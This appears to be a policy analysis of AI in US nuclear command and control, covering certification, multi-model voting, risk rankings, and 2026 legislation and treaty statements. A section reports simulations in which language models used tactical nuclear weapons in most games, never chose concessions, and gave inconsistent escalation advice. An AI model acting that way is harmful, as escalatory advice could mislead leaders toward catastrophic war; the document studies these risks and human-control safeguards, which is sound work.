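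AI could help at this stage by separating real preparations from decoys, weather and faults. But it would have no past examples of this kind of event, and the attacker may have altered its baseline for normal activity. Hays also worries that a forecasting tool might suggest striking first before political leaders had time to examine the idea.

An intercontinental attack would give 15 to 30 minutes of warning. Missiles launched from submarines or from within the region might give only a few. In that time officials hold a series of conferences, first to assess the warning, then to confirm the attack and prepare a response, and finally to send any order. Better warning data could allow a longer discussion among more people, if officials used the time that way.

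Hays thinks AI could help the President choose a response by simulating an adversary's reactions and identifying options that advisers had missed, though hurried leaders might treat its advice as the answer. The value of saving a few minutes also depends on when the United States would fire, which it deliberately keeps vague. It might fire after a confirmed warning, after the first explosions, or only once the attack was over.

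An order to use nuclear weapons goes out as a short encrypted message over several radio and satellite links at once. If an enemy jams some of them, AI could find another route faster than a human operator. But the same software might bypass an important official, so that authority in practice passes to whoever is still connected. At the weapon, AI could check codes and look for signs of tampering. Speed may be a drawback there, because designers built the weapon's locks to slow the process and leave time for human oversight.

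After a first strike, leaders would need to know which of their forces had survived. AI could combine satellite images, radar and intercepted signals into an estimate much faster than analysts could. But leaders would have few ways to check the estimate, because many of their sensors and communication links would have been destroyed. If it undercounted the surviving forces, it could push them toward using the weapons they had left.

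### Three levels of risk and six recommendations

Hays sorts possible uses by how bad the consequences could be. The table below shortens the list.

| Level | Possible consequence | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High | Catastrophic or irreversible | Carrying out a strike without human approval; launch-on-warning decisions driven by opaque models; crisis advice that hurried leaders treat as authoritative; detection of false signals tied to automatic retaliation |
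| Medium | Worse decisions, more errors or instability | Rerouting communications; help with targeting or assigning forces; sorting and ranking information in command centers |
| Low | Little direct strategic effect | Checking the condition of sensors and links; predictive maintenance; training simulators that imitate an adversary |

The high-risk entries mostly describe bad ways of using a tool. Crisis advice, for instance, is high-risk when leaders treat it as authoritative, and launch decisions are high-risk when the models are opaque or unverified. This is realistic, but it makes the table hard to apply before a crisis, because a reviewer can inspect software more easily than predict how people will use it. The table also has no intermediate entry for a system that merges early-warning data and leaves the judgment to people, although Hays calls merging that data a promising use of AI.

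The six recommendations for NC3 are mainly design principles:

1. Put resilience and backup ahead of speed, so that the failure of one part does not bring down the rest.
2. Make AI systems explainable, and have independent teams audit them.
3. Design the system around human judgment instead of adding a nominal human in the loop. A screen could show the trade-offs between several courses, including diplomatic ones, where it might otherwise offer a yes-or-no choice.
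4. Protect AI against cyberattacks, poisoned data and deception.
5. Prepare for rivals' AI systems to interact with American ones in ways that nobody planned.
6. Use AI to adapt nuclear plans and assess damage after an attack, within strict limits.

The first and third are the most useful to a designer because they settle what should give way when speed conflicts with deliberation. Hays supports the first by arguing that automation aboard the USS Vincennes sped up events until the crew could no longer deliberate. In Kahn and colleagues' account, the crew rejected a correct identification by the ship's own system, which suggests a different lesson. In both accounts the crew needed more time, but only Hays puts most of the blame on the automation.

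The second recommendation is the hardest to meet. Hays concedes that a system's output becomes harder to explain as the system becomes more capable. Company secrets and military classification also make explanation harder. A rule that allowed only explainable systems near a launch decision would probably exclude the most capable models, and Hays does not say whether that is the intention.

### Certifying software that changes

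A system with a formal role in NC3 normally needs nuclear certification. Hays describes this as a rigorous process for making sure the system works exactly as intended and adds no error, ambiguity or weakness to the chain of command, even under attack. The main US missile-warning satellites are certified. The detailed rules are classified.

Certification works best for a closed system with fixed parts. Engineers specify what the system should do, test it, and then control any changes. Planners have therefore preferred deterministic software, which always produces the same output from the same input. Mishra and Reiner write that planners wanted systems whose reasoning was transparent, predictable and verifiable.

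Machine learning complicates this arrangement. Retraining a model to recognize a new type of missile may also change how it responds to an old one, so testing only the new skill is not enough. Some models can give different answers to the same question, so one correct answer proves little. Even if engineers froze a model after certification, it could become unsafe as rivals built new weapons and the Pentagon replaced its sensors.

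Much of the incoming data may also lack certification. The Pentagon is adding many smaller satellites, some of them commercial, and deploying them faster than officials can decide how to certify such networks. Hays suggests that a report from the certified satellites alone might be enough to wake the President, and asks how much weight to give poorer data from the others. An AI tool that merged the two would have to set that weight in its own calculations, where operators might not notice it.

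One of Hays's own safeguards would add to the problem. Experts with security clearances would flag and correct an AI system's outputs under a scheme modeled on Wikipedia, and a record of every version would let them undo bad changes. Hays prefers prompt corrections to periodic updates and expects the corrections to take minutes to hours. Many would come too late in an attack with 15 to 30 minutes of warning. The scheme could be valuable between crises, but correcting the model itself frequently would keep changing certified software. Either the reviewers would have to recertify it constantly, or someone would have to decide which changes were too small to require recertification.

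### Several models that check one another

Hays also proposes building several fully independent AI systems for NC3. One would run day to day, and two more would stay isolated until an elevated alert, when officials would compare the recommendations of all three. Maven is a partial precedent. The Pentagon had several companies train separate object-recognition models for it and used the overlap between their results as a check.

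How much this helps depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Hays gives no figures, but as an illustration, suppose each of three models raises a false alarm in 1% of cases, and officials accept an alarm when at least two models agree. If the errors are independent, the chance that a particular pair is wrong together is 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. With three possible pairs, the total is about 0.03%. In 1,000 ambiguous cases, officials would expect less than one false alarm, compared with ten from a single model.

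If half of each model's errors share one cause, such as a flaw in the training data, all three models are wrong together in 0.5% of cases, and voting cannot correct the error. Independent errors add less than 0.01%, so the total stays at about 0.5%. Officials would expect five false alarms in the same 1,000 cases. Using three models would only halve the error rate, and it would make each remaining error look much more convincing.

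In NC3, the three models' errors are likely to have shared causes. All three would probably train on similar simulations and the same old sensor records, and in a crisis they would read the same live data. Different companies might build them, but companies often use similar methods. Isolating two of the models would protect them from someone who broke into the first, but not from a decoy that fooled all three. The two-sensor rule provides more independence because infrared and radar sensors detect different physical effects. A closer equivalent to that rule would give one model only the infrared data and another only the radar data.

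The voting rule also affects the "always" half of always/never. If officials acted only when all three models agreed, false alarms would become rarer still. But if each model independently missed 1% of real attacks, the rule would reject a true warning in about 3% of attacks because at least one model had missed it.

Hays calls the idea both "algorithmic voting" and "structured dissent," but these would work differently in a crisis. A vote would reduce the three models' answers to one, while structured dissent would show leaders that the models disagreed. Showing the disagreement is more honest and fits Hays's wish to leave room for political judgment, but someone would have to explain a two-to-one split to the President within minutes. Used this way, the extra models would be most useful for warning leaders of uncertainty, provided that leaders did not treat agreement among the models as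 proof.

### Who could refuse an AI system

Hays considers it a crucial gap that no body has the legal power to certify AI for NC3, and proposes a National NC3 AI Certification Authority with experts from the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, federally funded research centers and civilian life. It would set minimum standards for performance, robustness, explainability, cybersecurity and governance. It would also oversee independent testing, review each stage of deployment, and require a new certificate when a model or its surroundings changed materially.

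An authority of this kind could keep a system out of service by refusing to certify it. Refusal is much less certain under the FAS memo, which proposes a guidance document. The CDAO and STRATCOM could report a bad result, and the Nuclear Weapons Council could refuse to endorse a requirement, but the memo does not make passing the tests a condition of use. DARPA and the CDAO might also have no vote if they only attended a subcommittee. However, existing offices could begin the memo's work soon, while the new authority would presumably need an act of Congress, money and staff with rare clearances. Hays acknowledges that the authority's design needs further study.

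The two proposals would fit together, since the memo's tests would supply evidence for the authority's decisions. Officials would still have to decide how many errors were acceptable, which changes to a model were large enough to require new tests, and whether the President or the Secretary of Defense could overrule the authority's refusal. Neither author settles these points or says who would review an AI tool in an ordinary intelligence system if its findings later reached nuclear planners, the route that worries Shanahan. Reviewers would also need a plan for withdrawing an approved tool that began to fail during a crisis, because operators might no longer be used to working without it.

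## The February 2026 roundtable and what followed

On February 10, 2026, FAS and the Future of Life Institute held their second meeting on AI and nuclear weapons, a roundtable in Washington for more than 60 people from government, industry, universities, think tanks and philanthropy. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Representative Donald Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, also gave their views. The roundtable covered the whole nuclear enterprise, including weapon design, while the 2025 workshop had concentrated on the command system. Participants also discussed what lessons the nuclear age could offer for AI policy and whether AI could reduce nuclear risks.

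The Federation of American Scientists published its report in March, with background papers by Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Austin Long of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had worked on strategic stability for the Pentagon's Joint Staff. From the discussion, FAS found that comparing AI with nuclear weapons is informative but incomplete, and that the risk of AI in the nuclear enterprise varies widely with how it is used. It also found that the most urgent gap is institutional, because testing, norms and understanding between AI developers and nuclear officials all lag behind the development of new uses.

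### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Private companies build most advanced AI for commercial customers, whereas governments built and controlled nuclear weapons. FAS puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at under $50 billion and current investment in AI data centers at over $400 billion. The U.S. government therefore cannot manage AI through the secrecy and direct control it used for nuclear weapons, and needs the companies' cooperation.

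Panda's main example of a bad comparison is the one people sometimes make between computing power and fissile material. Only two isotopes are suitable for the core of a nuclear weapon, and one of them does not occur naturally. Inspectors can account for all the relevant material in a country without nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency can define what quantity is significant. It is much harder to say how much computing power makes an AI system dangerous, because the danger also depends on data, training methods and the system's design. Private firms also make chips and distribute them around the world, while states have always monopolized the nuclear material in weapons programs.

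Limits on computing power would be even less useful for controlling AI in NC3. A model that classifies radar signals may need little computing power, so inspectors could not tell from a count of a country's chips whether its warning system used such a model. They would have to see the software and the procedures for using it, which nuclear states guard closely.

Panda thinks some nuclear practices are worth copying. The United States vets people who work with nuclear weapons through its Personnel Reliability Program. Panda would expand the program as AI spreads into NC3, partly because of reports that dealing with AI systems has changed some people's behavior. Panda also points out that misperception, poor communication and organizational failures drove the Cuban Missile Crisis and other dangerous moments. Better software would not protect an organization that skimped on testing to keep up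 with a rival.

### Eight places for AI, and the case for delay

The roundtable identified eight areas of the nuclear enterprise that could use AI. Five are the functions set out in US command doctrine: situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force management and force direction. The other three are research and development, communications, and diagnostics and maintenance. Risk varies most in force direction, where possible uses range from more resilient crisis communications to fully automated launch.

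Participants considered research and development less risky. Long expects AI to speed up weapon design mainly for countries with plenty of test data, above all the United States. China has the money and computers but far less test data, and could advance very quickly if it resumed full-scale testing. Using AI in research and development could therefore contribute to an arms race even with little risk of accident.

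The 2025 workshop had debated whether AI would give a president more time to think. One panelist at the roundtable made the new point that delay itself can calm a crisis. When governments communicate through diplomats and other human channels, they move more slowly and with more restraint. Delay can also give officials time to discover that a report was false, or a leader time to back away from a threat. FAS adopted the idea in its conclusion, calling the option of restraint "itself a policy objective."

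Delay helps only a government whose forces can survive an attack. It also conflicts with the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which calls for an "AI-first" military and treats adoption as a race. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball 2026) quotes the head of STRATCOM telling Congress in March that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission. In the quoted statement, the commander mentions analyzing "vast data streams" but does not identify which nuclear systems use AI.

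### From a paper handbook to an AI adviser

Long's paper asks at what point a decision aid would begin to change the decision. US presidents already have one, the Nuclear Decision Handbook or "Black Book", a binder of reference material for decisions under time pressure. Long imagines replacing it in stages:

1. A tablet shows the same information.
2. Three-dimensional displays replace some of the text and diagrams.
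3. Links to databases let the president look things up without a staff officer.
4. The software infers from the president's searches what he or she wants to know, and supplies it.
5. The software recommends courses of action, with the pros and cons of each, using criteria set in advance.

Long thinks each stage could be reasonable but probably adds risk, because researchers are only beginning to understand how advanced AI affects human judgment. The biggest change may come when the software starts predicting what the president wants to know. Until then the president chooses what to look up, but a system that anticipates questions also influences which ones the president never asks. Setting the criteria in advance would not make the advice neutral either, because someone would have to decide how to weigh, say, destroying enemy missiles against killing civilians.

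Long's historical example of a system that decides by itself, rather than advising, is Perimetr, a semi-automated Soviet command system. Once someone had activated it and certain conditions were met, it would enable a nuclear launch without further action by the leadership. Long attributes Perimetr to Soviet politics. A government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike can delegate authority to commanders or arrange a clear succession, and the United States has done both at various times. The Soviet Union had no clear line of succession, and its civilian leaders and military did not trust each other, so it delegated authority to a machine instead.

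Long suggests that a similar leader today might want an AI imitation of their judgment to take over after their death, but AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to delegate launch to machines. Perimetr is at least a partial counterexample, although someone had to activate it first. Long's account also suggests that a warning about technical faults might not deter such a leader, who may fear a disloyal general more than a software error.

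### Why the risk rankings conflict

The experts who contributed to the FAS work rate the same uses differently. The 2025 policy memo offers tests rather than a ranking. The ratings are roughly as follows.

| Source | Early warning | Planning | Decision support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 workshop | Low stakes, for rule-based software | Higher risk | Higher risk |
| Hays | Promising for merging data; high risk if tied to launch | Medium | Medium for sorting information; high for crisis advice that leaders treat as authoritative |
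| 2026 roundtable | May raise the risk of accidental error | No rating | Potentially extreme risk |
| Long | Modest added risk | Less risky | Riskier at each stage toward an AI adviser |

Different definitions explain much of the disagreement about planning. The workshop grouped planning with targeting and decision support. Long's main examples of planning are sorting satellite images, which already involves machine learning, and modeling bomber routes. Analysts can usually check such work before a crisis, and Long thinks such work might prevent mistakes like the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Workshop participants worried most about outputs that people could not check but had to act on quickly, so they might well have accepted these examples.

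Long and Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, disagree about using AI for adaptive planning, which means creating new nuclear options during a crisis or war. The definitions do not explain this disagreement. Long thinks teams of people and AI would be particularly useful for adaptive planning, though new options could arrive faster than leaders could consider them. By the workshop's standards, this would be among the riskier uses. Kimball would ban AI from both adaptive targeting and choosing targets for nuclear war plans. Long is more cautious about software that reassigns missiles during an attack, for example after one fails at launch, and puts it at the risky end even with presidential authorization.

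The raters also use different baselines. Long asks how much risk AI would add to the existing process, while the workshop focused more on what could go wrong. The difference matters most for early warning. Long considers the added risk of false alarms modest because the system is already highly automated. But the workshop's "low stakes" rating applied only to rule-based software, and Long would go further by giving the system intelligence on an enemy's readiness and patrols.

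That could improve accuracy on average but be dangerous in a crisis. Suppose an ambiguous heat signal normally implies odds of one to 1,000 that a launch is real, and the software multiplies those odds by ten when enemy forces are on alert. The same signal would then imply odds of one to 100. Governments often raise their alert levels in a crisis because they are afraid, so the system would become more likely to mistake a false alarm for a real launch just when that mistake could do the most harm.

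### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Two studies in 2026 tested how language models behave when asked to make or recommend nuclear decisions. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each of the 329 turns, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident.

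Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Full nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulated accidents escalated its choices. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when losing.

GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of the open-ended games and in all of the games with a deadline. This fits the roundtable's concern about speed, but it is weak evidence because, as Payne acknowledges, the deadline games also had different scenarios. The models were also playing to win against other models, not advising a president.

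*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) studied single recommendations. Researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation, and varied the country and wording to produce 9,514 questions. Eight models answered each question five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use either conventional or nuclear force.

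Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its escalation answers, but nuclear threats were much more common. The two together made up between 8% and 23% of answers, depending on the model. Averaged across the models, the combined rate was 31% when the question named North Korea as the country deciding and 10% when it named the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine.

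The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. Part of this may come from the test settings, which allowed random variation and changed the order of the options each time. Still, a president who asked only once would not know that a second attempt might have produced a different recommendation. Consistency does not guarantee safety either, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

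The two studies' rates of nuclear use look very different, partly because one counts games with many turns and the other counts single answers. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in most games in one study and almost never chose them in the other. A test of isolated questions could therefore miss escalation that builds over a long exchange. Neither study compared the models with people facing the same scenarios, and neither tested a system that the military uses for nuclear decisions. Jensen and colleagues recommend separately testing any configured system, since its instructions, documents and tools could change its behavior.

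### Five policy options and function creep

The Federation of American Scientists presents five policy options for discussion. The government could:

- set explicit limits on AI in nuclear decisions, with no AI authority to launch
- build a testing system specifically for nuclear uses, covering people and software together
- start with lower-risk uses such as maintenance, logistics and finding cyber weaknesses
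- create regular channels between AI developers, officials, military operators and the national laboratories, including for reporting incidents
- build norms gradually, without waiting for one comprehensive institution

The most important addition to the 2025 recommendations is a safeguard against function creep, in which a tool approved for a minor task is gradually used for more dangerous ones. FAS wants to require a new review, new tests and new authorization before each such change in use. For instance, the military might approve software to sort satellite images for analysts, later use its output to judge whether an enemy is preparing an attack, and finally use it to suggest targets. Each step might look small and involve no change to the code. If only software updates triggered reviews, these new uses would go unreviewed, so officials would also need to record who uses each output and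 for what.

Even maintenance could need such barriers. Long includes routine updates of cryptographic keys among the low-risk jobs for AI agents. But if those keys protect nuclear orders, an error could stop a real order from getting through, which would violate the "always" half of always/never.

### "Converging Risks" and the end of the project

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) brought together the project's work on nuclear weapons, biology, cyber security and military AI. It appeared in May, after workshops that more than 300 people attended. It defines risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence. In NC3, a threat might be an enemy that can feed false data to a warning system, a vulnerability might be staff who cannot check the output, and the consequence might be a mistaken launch.

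Because the formula multiplies its three factors, modest increases compound. If AI raised each factor by 20%, the total risk would rise by about 73%. But nobody can measure the factors that precisely for NC3, and they are not independent. A faster attack, for example, also leaves staff less time to check the data. The formula is most useful for finding a weak point. Since the consequence of a nuclear launch is always catastrophic, most of the practical work is reducing the threats and vulnerabilities.

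For military decision support and "nuclear-adjacent systems," the Federation of American Scientists recommends risk-based approval, independent review, audit logs and tests of how people use the system. These recommendations broadly agree with the earlier NC3 papers but set no pass mark or deadline. The federation's *FAS FLI AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) argues that analysts should often study the people and machines together, rather than the model alone.

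In March, FAS said the project would end with a summit in May. In a later post, it described the closing event as a gala for more than 200 people at the International Spy Museum, marking the report's release. The post contains no new position on NC3.

### Official rules in 2026

The Pentagon's main policy changes in 2026 encouraged faster use of AI. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive action against the company in February and March. The disputed safeguards did not concern NC3, but roundtable participants had wanted AI companies to set their own limits on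 nuclear launch authority, and the dispute showed how much pressure a major customer can put on such limits.

On June 5, President Trump told the Pentagon to remove unnecessary barriers to deploying AI. According to Small Wars Journal, the Pentagon had 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons.

Congress had included a subtitle on AI in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The Senate committee's draft for fiscal 2027 would prohibit AI in any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon." The draft is firmer than Section 1638, which states only what AI "should" not do. However, Liang notes that it does not ban AI from nuclear targeting. Its prohibition on launch decisions also does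 not cover the warning and advice that precede them.

The draft would also create a database of AI failures and near misses and require realistic testing. The office responsible for the tests faces a proposed two-thirds budget cut. The House committee's version is less specific, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that it would extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning. Lawmakers thus share some of the concern about planning raised at the 2025 workshop.

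A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, would go further than the FAS memo by making tests a condition of use. A senior official would have to confirm in writing that a high-consequence AI system had met requirements for testing, human override, backup procedures and continuous monitoring. The official would come from the Pentagon, not from the independent authority that Hays proposed. The bill's definition of high-consequence uses includes NC3, but the list of uses that the Secretary of Defense must designate mentions only nuclear target selection, launch and detonation, so early-warning software might escape review.

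None of these proposals had become law by late October. The House passed its defense bill 216 to 212 on July 22, a week after Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version over the war in Iran, according to Lee (2026) in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. On October 22, the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, was still urging Congress to limit military AI in the final act.

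Liang traces most of the Senate text to bills by Democratic lawmakers and does not mention FAS. In 2023, two years before the first FAS workshop, Markey and three House members had sought a ban on AI launch decisions. The overlap with FAS's proposals is therefore not evidence that FAS influenced the bill.

The UN General Assembly adopted the nonbinding Resolution 80/23 on December 1, 2025. Kimball quotes it as urging nuclear states to publish policies ensuring that command systems that use AI remain under human control and do not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.

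Russia and the United States addressed human control in their national reports for the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Russia wrote that human judgment plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear affairs. It had previously been the only one of the treaty's five nuclear powers without a comparable pledge. The United States promised a human in the loop "for informing and executing" the President's decisions, much as it had in its 2022 joint paper with Britain and France. In the passages quoted here, neither country specified what the human must be able to do.

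Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) offers a fuller standard than either government or FAS. Pugwash, an international group of scientists concerned with disarmament, gathered 20 specialists in July. According to Pugwash, meaningful control requires that decision-makers understand the system, can challenge its output, have independent assessments, and keep the time and authority to reject its advice. In September, Kimball wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that the nuclear states had still not held sustained talks on how each would put human control into practice.
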